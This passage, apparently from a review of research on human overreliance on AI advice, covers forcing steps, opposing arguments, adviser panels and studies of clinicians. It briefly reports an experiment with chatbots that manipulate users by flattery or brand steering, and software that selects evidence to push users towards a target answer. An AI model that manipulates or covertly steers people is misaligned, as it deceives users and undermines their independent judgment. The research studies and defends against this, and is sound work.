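An explanation can act as a forcing step if it leaves something out for the person to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested such partial explanations on shortest-path tasks and on spelling and grammar tasks. They reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further.

Partial explanations did worse than full ones, so the gaps did not make people think hard enough to compensate for the missing information. The simplest reading is that partial explanations helped because of what they included. People can check a complete path by adding up its parts, which is harder when some are missing. Withholding part of an explanation is more likely to be worthwhile when the full one persuades people without helping them check, but these two tasks do not test that case. As in the meal experiment, people with a high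 need for cognition benefited more from explanations.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer tasks, in which an AI writes a plan and then a draft. The 214 participants each reviewed five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. In three of the tasks, the plan had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and the error carried over into the draft.

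After a first look, one group had to pick at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if that step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

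The group that was asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that was asked "what if" accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but this holds only in comparison with the "what if" question. Combining the questions brought no clear benefit. Participants considered the "what if" question more helpful, another case in which users' opinions did not match their performance.

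The control group was also a demanding comparison because its members already had a reason to think. They too had to write feedback, with a bonus for doing it well.

In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, however, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the question about assumptions as in the control group (odds ratio 0.45). But the same analysis implies that tasks with errors were easier than those without, although participants did worse on the tasks with errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they resolve the contradiction, the study is weak evidence that either question is better than none.

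The wording of the questions may still matter. A person has to compare a step with the task to say what the step assumes, and may notice that it doesn't fit, but they can imagine a step failing without asking whether it was the right step.

### Where forcing added nothing

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to the summary in Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of the steps reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, and they failed most markedly among people with a low need for cognition.

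The contrast with the meal experiment may be due to the task. People could see the missing ingredient in the photograph, but they couldn't check at the time whether a patient would become violent, however hard they thought. Other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast, and only a study that applied the same steps to both kinds of task could settle it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no benefit from cognitive forcing in their experiment on chatbots that manipulate users, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Their software monitors a conversation and warns the user about such tactics. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices.

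| | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warnings | 71.7% |
| Warnings during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Warnings that also required a written reply | 63.0% |

The plain warnings clearly reduced compliance. The result for warnings with a written reply did not differ significantly from either of the other two. The experiment therefore gives no sign that writing added to the benefit, but it doesn't show that writing undid it. With about 30 people per group, it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

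More demanding steps can also do harm. *Who Does What?* cites work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue, in which doctors who get too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

### Choosing a step

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for adding forcing steps to working software, so the one below is a starting point assembled from these results.

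Before adding a forcing step, a designer should test whether users can spot the AI's errors by thinking longer. A few users can review old cases that the AI got wrong and look for the mistakes, with unlimited time but only the information on the screen. If they can't find them, a forcing step will slow users down without helping. The users need more information or a colleague who knows more.

If they can find them, the choice of step depends mainly on the work.

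| Step | Where it fits | Added time per case | Sign of clicking through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Users can often answer alone | Up to the time an unaided answer takes | First answers no better than guesses |
| Wait | Users have something to examine in the meantime | 30 seconds in the meal experiment | Users switch to another window until the wait ends |
| Recommendation on request | Users can handle most cases without help | One click | Users request it the moment a case opens |
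| Question about the content | The recommendation is long, such as a plan or report | About 11 seconds for the SLOW checklist | The same option every time, or one-word replies |

Having people answer before they see the recommendation is a sensible default for short decisions because it also records what they would have decided alone, although it can make them reluctant to change their answers. Any question put to them should require looking at the case, such as "Which ingredient in the photograph has the most carbohydrates?" People can answer "Are you sure?" without looking. If people have to wait for the recommendation, the message they see should be honest. The simulated AI in the meal experiment had nothing to process, and real software can show a message that the recommendation will appear in 30 seconds.

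### Deciding when to trigger it

Using a forcing step on every case wastes most of the added time on recommendations that are right. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective steps only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The table uses rates from the meal experiment to show how much this could matter. It assumes that a step adds 19 correct answers per 100 wrong recommendations and loses 5 per 100 right ones.

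| Share of recommendations that are wrong, among cases with the step | Correct answers gained | Correct answers lost | Net change per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.5 | −2.6 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 2.5 | +7.0 |

A 30-second wait per case adds 50 minutes per 100 cases in every row. Those 100 cases then include one more correct answer if a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, and seven more if half are wrong.

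At these rates, the step improves accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. This threshold depends heavily on the loss on right recommendations, which the experiment measured poorly. With a loss of 2 points instead of 5, the threshold would be about 10%, and with a loss of 10 points, about 34%. A pilot study should therefore measure both the gain and the loss. The threshold should be lower where accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

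The software can apply cognitive forcing to cases where the AI's confidence is low, provided that the AI makes more errors in those cases. It can also apply it to the kinds of case the AI has often got wrong before. If users answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, the software can add a further step, such as a question about the evidence, only when their answer differs from the AI's.

Using a forcing step only in selected cases creates two risks. The AI will make some mistakes with high confidence, and users may check less carefully when no step appears. They may also take the step as a hint that the AI is wrong, and reject correct recommendations along with wrong ones. Adding the step to a small random sample of the remaining cases makes it a less reliable hint and lets the designer fairly compare similar cases with and without the step.

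Someone who decides 200 cases a day would spend 100 minutes waiting if every case had a 30-second delay, and 20 minutes if a fifth of them did. Forcing steps may also become less effective when they are frequent. Computer security research summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people gradually stop noticing repeated warnings, though varying the warnings' appearance slows this down. People also disregard warnings more often when the warnings interrupt another task, so a forcing step should appear at a natural break, such as just before the user signs off a decision.

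### Checking for people who click through

Software can record how long people spend on a forcing step. If they finish it faster than anyone could read it, or if cases with the step take no longer than cases without it, they are probably not thinking about it. Changing the order of the options in a question reveals who always chooses the first one. These records should cover several weeks, because a step that holds people's attention on the first day may lose it after hundreds of cases.

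Spending longer on a step doesn't prove that people are thinking, since they can wait out 30 seconds while doing something else. A better test mixes in old cases with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong, and compares how often people correct the AI's errors with and without the step. Participants should make the same decisions as in their normal work. Some researchers instead ask people to predict the AI's answer from its explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues point out that this task makes people study the explanation. The task therefore acts as a strong forcing step itself, and the results will look better than those in actual use.

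If error recovery is no higher with the step than without it, the designer can try triggering it less often or asking a more specific question. If neither helps, the designer should remove the step, because it takes up users' time and may give managers false confidence that someone has checked the AI's work.

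## Showing the case against the recommendation

A forcing step gives people time to doubt a recommendation but no reasons to doubt it. Most explanations don't provide such reasons either, because they support the AI's answer. Some designs therefore also show the case against it. These designs can improve decisions if they make people doubt wrong recommendations more than right ones.

### Arguments for both answers

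Bansal and colleagues found no overall gain from highlighting the support for two answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested written arguments, using questions that few people could judge for themselves. Their 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned an early OpenAI language model, and answered again. Before questioning the model, half of them also read one argument it had written for each answer. The arguments were meant to counter confirmation bias by getting participants to consider the opposite answer.

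Each person answered four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly beforehand. Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments did make people more cautious. The odds they gave the model's answer typically rose about threefold if they had read both arguments and fivefold if they had not.

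When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than the others, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when it was right. If there was none, the 4-point overall difference came entirely from the questions the model got wrong, where it amounts to about 16 points. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the test they had planned did not clearly show that the arguments reduced movement towards wrong answers more than towards right ones.

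This design can create a false balance, because a weak case gets as much space as a strong one. Someone who can't tell which case is stronger may become unsure of a recommendation they should accept. Participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities than those who didn't, because the others mostly trusted a model that was usually right.

### A second model that disagrees

A designer can also take the opposing case from a second model that independently reached the other answer. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) had 178 people judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, using recommendations that were wrong on eight of them. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw highlighting on the words that supported it. A third saw the same highlighting, followed by the line "Another model predicts that this review is real" (or "deceptive")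 and the words supporting that answer. The last group saw the first model's evidence for both answers.

People who saw the second model's answer followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw one model's evidence, even when that evidence supported both answers. The disagreement between models therefore seems to matter more than the extra highlighting. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the dissent agreed with the AI about as often as a separate group who never saw its recommendations, so the dissent may simply have cancelled the AI's influence. Losing that influence did little harm here because people working alone were right 61% of the time, about as often as the AI was on these reviews, but it would do more harm with a more accurate AI.

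The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Another of their tests shows how useful a dissent would be in ordinary use. The first model was wrong on 38 of 320 reviews. A second model of similar accuracy disagreed with it on about 28 reviews and was right on about 15 of those. So the first model was wrong in more than half of the cases with a dissent, and in only about 8% of the others. A dissent is therefore a useful warning, but there was none for about 23 of the 38 errors, and users may be reassured when they see no dissent.

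Reingold and colleagues also describe how to produce a dissent on demand, by retraining a model until it changes its answer on the case. This worked for roughly 80% of the reviews. Users would then have an opposing argument in most cases, but seeing one would no longer be much of a sign that the recommendation is wrong.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In a 2023 position paper, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller proposes leaving out the recommendation. The person names a hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. The person can then examine other hypotheses the same way before deciding. A doctor who suspects a cold would see which symptoms fit a cold and which do not, instead of the software's reasons for diagnosing flu. Miller argues that people have to weigh the evidence if there is no answer to accept, and that they get help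 with the possibility they are considering.

The paper argues for the design but does not test it. A doctor who never thinks of dengue gets no evidence about it, which is likely to cause errors. Another likely error is that people examine only their favourite hypothesis and stop once they find enough support. Software could reduce both risks by suggesting hypotheses to examine, although a short list starts to resemble a recommendation. The design also withholds the AI's answer even when the AI is much more accurate than its users. Because users see no recommendation to follow or reject, an experimenter would have to compare their final accuracy with that of people who see one.

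*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes a related design in which a language model extends the user's own reasoning. It also mentions a compromise that keeps the recommendation but has a language model search the biomedical literature for evidence for and against it.

### One recommendation split by input

An AI that combines several kinds of input can show users when those inputs lead to conflicting assessments. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants saw three verdicts on the asking price: one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one overall. The researchers expected people to take a conflict between the first two as a warning, and they preregistered this hypothesis and their analysis.

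| | Overall verdict only | Split by input | Overall verdict, explained | Split by input, all explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| Followed right recommendations | 67.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong recommendations | 43.8% | 36.4% | 40.0% | 35.4% |

The top row, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, rose by 5.1 points from the plainest display to the fullest, but people did not get better at catching errors. The AI was right about 75 of every 100 cars. Following it more often added 7.2 right decisions on those cars and lost 2.1 on the other 25. If agreeing with the AI counts as following it, d-prime was 0.31 with the plainest display and 0.38 with the fullest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have made 75% of decisions right.

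Showing separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications affected decisions only when the two verdicts matched. Seeing the match raised the share of right recommendations that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong ones they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%.

This display can therefore lead people to count one opinion twice. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. Developers would first have to use old cases to check whether a conflict makes an error more likely, which it did not in this experiment.

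### Panels of AI advisers

Several models can act as a panel, in the hope that their different mistakes cancel out. If each adviser is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the value of a vote depends only on its margin:

*Odds that the majority is right* = [p ÷ (1 − p)]^margin

If advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a 2–1 or 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A 3–0 or 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, and a 5–0 majority 99%. Models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

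*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) compared panels of one, three and five advisers, each right 70% of the time. The 260 participants predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each person made 50 predictions. For each one, they gave their own answer first, then read every adviser's prediction and reasons in turn.

People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (typically 68% compared with 64%), but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The table shows how often people in the three-adviser groups switched from their own answer to the majority's.

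| | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income, 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

A single dissenter made people much less likely to switch, but in every row they switched about as often to wrong majorities as to right ones. Switching more after a unanimous vote was sensible, because the advisers were usually right when they all agreed. The new error is following advisers when they are unanimous and wrong, which is also when people feel most confident.

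After a 3–2 vote, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, whereas a 2–1 vote improved accuracy on all three tasks. The two margins count equally under the formula, so Tsuchiya and Baba may be right that five conflicting opinions confused people. A designer could avoid that confusion by showing the vote first and the individual reasons on request.

### Questions to the user

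An AI can raise doubts by asking questions instead of arguing. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested this on meal planning for people with diabetes. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not significantly improve their accuracy. Only 18 people saw this design, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

A larger test by Recchia and colleagues was no more encouraging. They paid 106 freelancers to read GPT-4's answer and argument for each of 48 questions, then research the question for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

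Experts judged that every list for a wrong answer contained at least one question likely to lead towards the truth, but such questions often made up less than half of the list. When a model can't locate its own mistake, its questions can lead people to confirm the parts it got right.

### Discussing the points of disagreement

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a person and an AI discuss why they disagree. Participants predicted whether a university would admit an applicant. For each attribute, such as grades, they moved a slider to show how much they thought it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI's sliders then appeared next to theirs, and they could discuss the differences with the AI in a chat window. Either could revise its assessment. The design is meant to make people examine their own reasons as well as the AI's,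 and to let them accept part of the AI's assessment.

The comparison group made a prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation with a feature-attribution explanation.

| | Ordinary explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Followed wrong recommendations | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 29% | 32% |

People rejected slightly more correct recommendations, but that increase could be due to chance, so they seem to have become more selective. This is a better pattern than in the used-car experiment. The evidence is limited because about 50 people used each version and each person judged only four applicants. Neither group did significantly better than people working alone.

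The researchers had also picked difficult applicants, on whom the AI was right only about half the time. If people kept rejecting right and wrong recommendations at the rates seen in the study, discussion would lose its advantage once the AI was right about 86% of the time. Ma and colleagues expect discussion to be most useful on cases that are hard for both the person and the AI.

### One disagreement on two screens

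Suppose a person would reject an applicant and the AI recommends admission. These invented figures show how each reached a conclusion, starting from a 50% chance.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | −5 | +13 |
| Recommendation letters | −10 | −6 |
| Statement of purpose | +5 | +3 |
| Chance of admission | 40% (reject) | 60% (admit) |

A dissenting explanation would show "The model predicts admission", with the grades and statement highlighted, and below it "Another model predicts rejection", with the letters highlighted. The person would learn that another model shares their view, but not that grades account for 18 of the 20 points by which they differ from the first model.

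On the discussion screen, both columns of the table appear as sliders, and the difference over grades stands out. The person might type that these grades are below average for the applicants. The software replies with figures from past applications, and a language model rates the strength of the person's argument from 0 to 1. The AI's slider for grades then moves:

*AI's new opinion* = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − U + S)

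U is the AI's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1, and S is the strength of the argument. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.3, the AI's opinion of the grades falls from +13 to +7 and its estimate falls to 54%, so it still recommends admission. If S is 0.9 instead, its opinion of the grades falls to +2.2 and its estimate to 49.2%, so it recommends rejection.

Arguments get a higher rating for qualities such as clarity, logic and depth, which a mistaken argument can also have. An articulate person could therefore persuade the AI to drop a correct recommendation, then take its agreement as confirmation that they were right. Designers can limit this risk by keeping the AI's original estimate on screen, as this system does.

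### Choosing what to show case by case

Software can also decide which evidence to show in each case. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a short comment on how each fact about a person might bear on an AI's prediction of their income or of whether they would reoffend. Showing all the comments at once, or one at a time in random order, did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance on the AI.

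The researchers then developed software to select comments. It predicts what the user would answer alone and combines that with the AI's recommendation to produce a target answer. It uses data on how earlier participants reacted to choose the comments most likely to move the user towards the target, and stops when no further comment would help. When the target matched the AI's recommendation, about two-thirds of the chosen comments supported the recommendation. When the target differed, only 11% supported the recommendation for incomes and 15% for reoffending.

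In a second experiment, with 844 people, those who saw the selected comments followed fewer wrong recommendations on both tasks, with no significant change in how often they rejected correct ones. They were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation when predicting incomes, but not when predicting reoffending. They also read fewer comments than people who saw them in random order (3.0 compared with 4.9 per income prediction).

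In this design, software selects evidence to lead users to a target answer. If that answer is wrong, most of what they read may mislead them, and they have no independent view of the case to correct it. Li and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the method, for example to push judges towards harsher decisions about certain groups. None of their participants saw the target answer, so the experiment can't show whether steering people with selected comments works better than openly telling them what the software concluded.

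## Evidence from professionals

In most of the experiments so far, members of the public were paid to do unfamiliar tasks for about an hour. Doctors know their task and are responsible for the result, which could make them harder to mislead, but they often work in a hurry. They may also be too sure of their own judgment to take advice they need.

### Physicians and lay people on the same task

Few studies give professionals and lay people the same cases. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes one published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They received an AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a language model's explanation, or images of similar conditions. Some of the explanations were deliberately poor.

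Explanations increased the AI's influence on lay people. When the AI was right, showing its diagnoses with explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other displays did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and 14.6% without them.

Physicians were better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. The AI's diagnosis improved their accuracy by 25.8% on its own and by 17.7% with an explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which is useful in a clinic because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist. The overall gains don't show whether explanations helped physicians reject the AI's errors.

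### Planted errors and experience

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

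| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so they don't show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably made the later wrong suggestions more persuasive, as a perfect record did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

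Other evidence on experience is less consistent. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI answers more often. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants viewed the X-rays on their own devices, so the radiographers lacked some advantages they have at work.

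### Heatmaps from a biased AI

In a randomised study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could help clinicians notice a serious defect in an AI model. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause.

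The AI displayed a score for each disease. In some cases the scores came from an ordinary model, and in others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high pneumonia score to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray that influenced the score. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis. Similar clues helped Ribeiro and colleagues' students notice the snow.

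Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the AI changed that.

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, and even that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be biased in this way, so many may not have known what to look for. At these rates, an AI without heatmaps would do more harm than good if it behaved like the biased versions for more than about one patient in five.

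Later studies have not shown that heatmaps add much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second increase is about seven more correct readings out of 875 and could be due to chance or to looking at the scan a third time.

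Studies of explanations can't detect overreliance if they use only correct advice, as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) did.

### Doctors advised by language models

Language models give doctors a written argument, which can mislead even doctors who have had AI training. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's answers. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

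*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they receive training in AI. This can be true even though trained doctors remain vulnerable to the models' errors, because spotting bad answers is a different skill from getting more out of good ones.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planting errors. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each read the same 20 cases, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons,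 or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

| Display | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The lower figure in each range is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was sound, and the higher figure is for cases where both were wrong.

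Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 also answered more cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning (16) than when it gave the bare diagnosis (15) or the list (13), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice.

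Two attempts to adjust for this produced different results. One analysis controlled statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and still found an advantage for the reasoning. The other used only cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists scored 94% on those cases with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 78% alone, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The second analysis leaves out the cases where the displays differed most, but it compares the displays more fairly. The experiment therefore supports using GPT-4's advice more strongly than it supports showing its reasoning.

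The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Yet radiologists mostly gave the first diagnosis. The seven cases may have been unusually deceptive, since they were not the same cases GPT-4 got wrong with the other displays.

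Overreliance is harder to detect in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in which specialists received a chatbot's assessment of some patients. A classifier could not tell the notes on these patients from the notes on others, and the investigators call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. This result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the notes overall would look much the same if a doctor accepted one wrong diagnosis in fifty.

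### When experts reject good advice

The 93 cancers on which British pairs of readers overruled the AI show how harmful underreliance can be. An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, helps explain how underreliance arises. Professional radiologists estimated the probability that chest X-rays showed various conditions. Depending on the version of the experiment, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, both or neither. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's output, and the AI gave no explanations.

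The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing them improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists were also more accurate when they saw the patient's history, which the AI did not use.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the two opinions correctly. In simplified form,

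*Odds after the advice* = odds before the advice × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

The strength of the evidence is the AI's odds for this patient divided by the odds for a typical patient, and w is the weight the radiologist gives that evidence. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts the chance at 30% for this patient, and the AI says 70%. The AI's evidence multiplies the odds by 9.3. If the two opinions are independent, a radiologist who gives the AI full weight (w = 1) should put the chance at 80%. With half weight (w = 0.5), the radiologist would reach only 57% and might not order a test the patient needs.

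The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated its opinion as independent when it was partly based on the same visible signs. If the radiologist and the AI have both noticed the same shadow, the AI's 70% should count for less than it does in the formula, and the right answer is below 80%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct the first mistake but worsen the second. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

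In a follow-up study of 140 radiologists, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would benefit from it. Wrong AI predictions worsened the radiologists' performance. A hospital therefore can't assume its senior radiologists will know when to overrule the software.

Doctors can be misled by AI advice even when they rate it poorly. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays as lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human expert. But inaccurate advice made their diagnoses less accurate regardless of where they thought it came from.

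Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI without rejecting any of its recommendations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians using the model had to decide what to ask it, so some may never have seen the answer that would have helped.

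Doctors do change their minds when the advice is directly in front of them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, made decisions and then revised them with help from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% when she was a Black woman. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without the AI, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

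### Whether explanations reduce underreliance

Prinster and colleagues (2024, *Radiology*) tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, some of it deliberately wrong. The advice came with either a marking on the relevant part of the X-ray or a comparison with typical images from other patients. The researchers also varied the AI's stated confidence.

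| | Marked region | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians lost fewer correct diagnoses when the region was marked, and marking it appeared to do little harm when the AI was wrong. At these rates, marking the region gives better results than showing comparison images if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when they saw a marked region.

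Prinster and colleagues found that physicians more readily accepted advice without spending long on it when the AI marked a region, whether or not the advice was right, so the marking did not necessarily help them check it better. The AI's stated confidence had no clear effect on how confident physicians felt or how useful they found the AI. Every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than none.

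The evidence from other studies is weaker. When Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians used the ordinary AI, heatmaps raised their accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In the *Nature Medicine* study, written explanations did not detectably improve physicians' accuracy. Marking a region may help a doctor who would otherwise overlook something visible, but it helps less if the doctor has already seen the region and judged it harmless, as the British readers may have done with some of the cancers they dismissed.

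### Screening proposals for a competition

Outside medicine, there is often no later test result to show who was right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied a task without one at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Evaluators decided which of 48 proposals on fair access to healthcare should pass the first round. They worked alone, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, or with the recommendation and a rationale. The researchers did not deliberately insert errors into the AI's output, and they later compared decisions with those of four experts.

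In the trade press, Wright's (2026) *AI explanations may do more harm than good* exaggerates the evaluators' expertise by describing all 228 as experienced. Lane and colleagues report that 72 were experts and 156 were volunteers from the community. They counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, including staff and financial sponsors. The effects were similar in both groups, but this shows little about how specialists in global health would respond.

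Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a factual criterion, including a rationale made no difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. When the criterion was a matter of judgment, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Rationales can be most persuasive on judgment criteria because readers have no fact to check them against.

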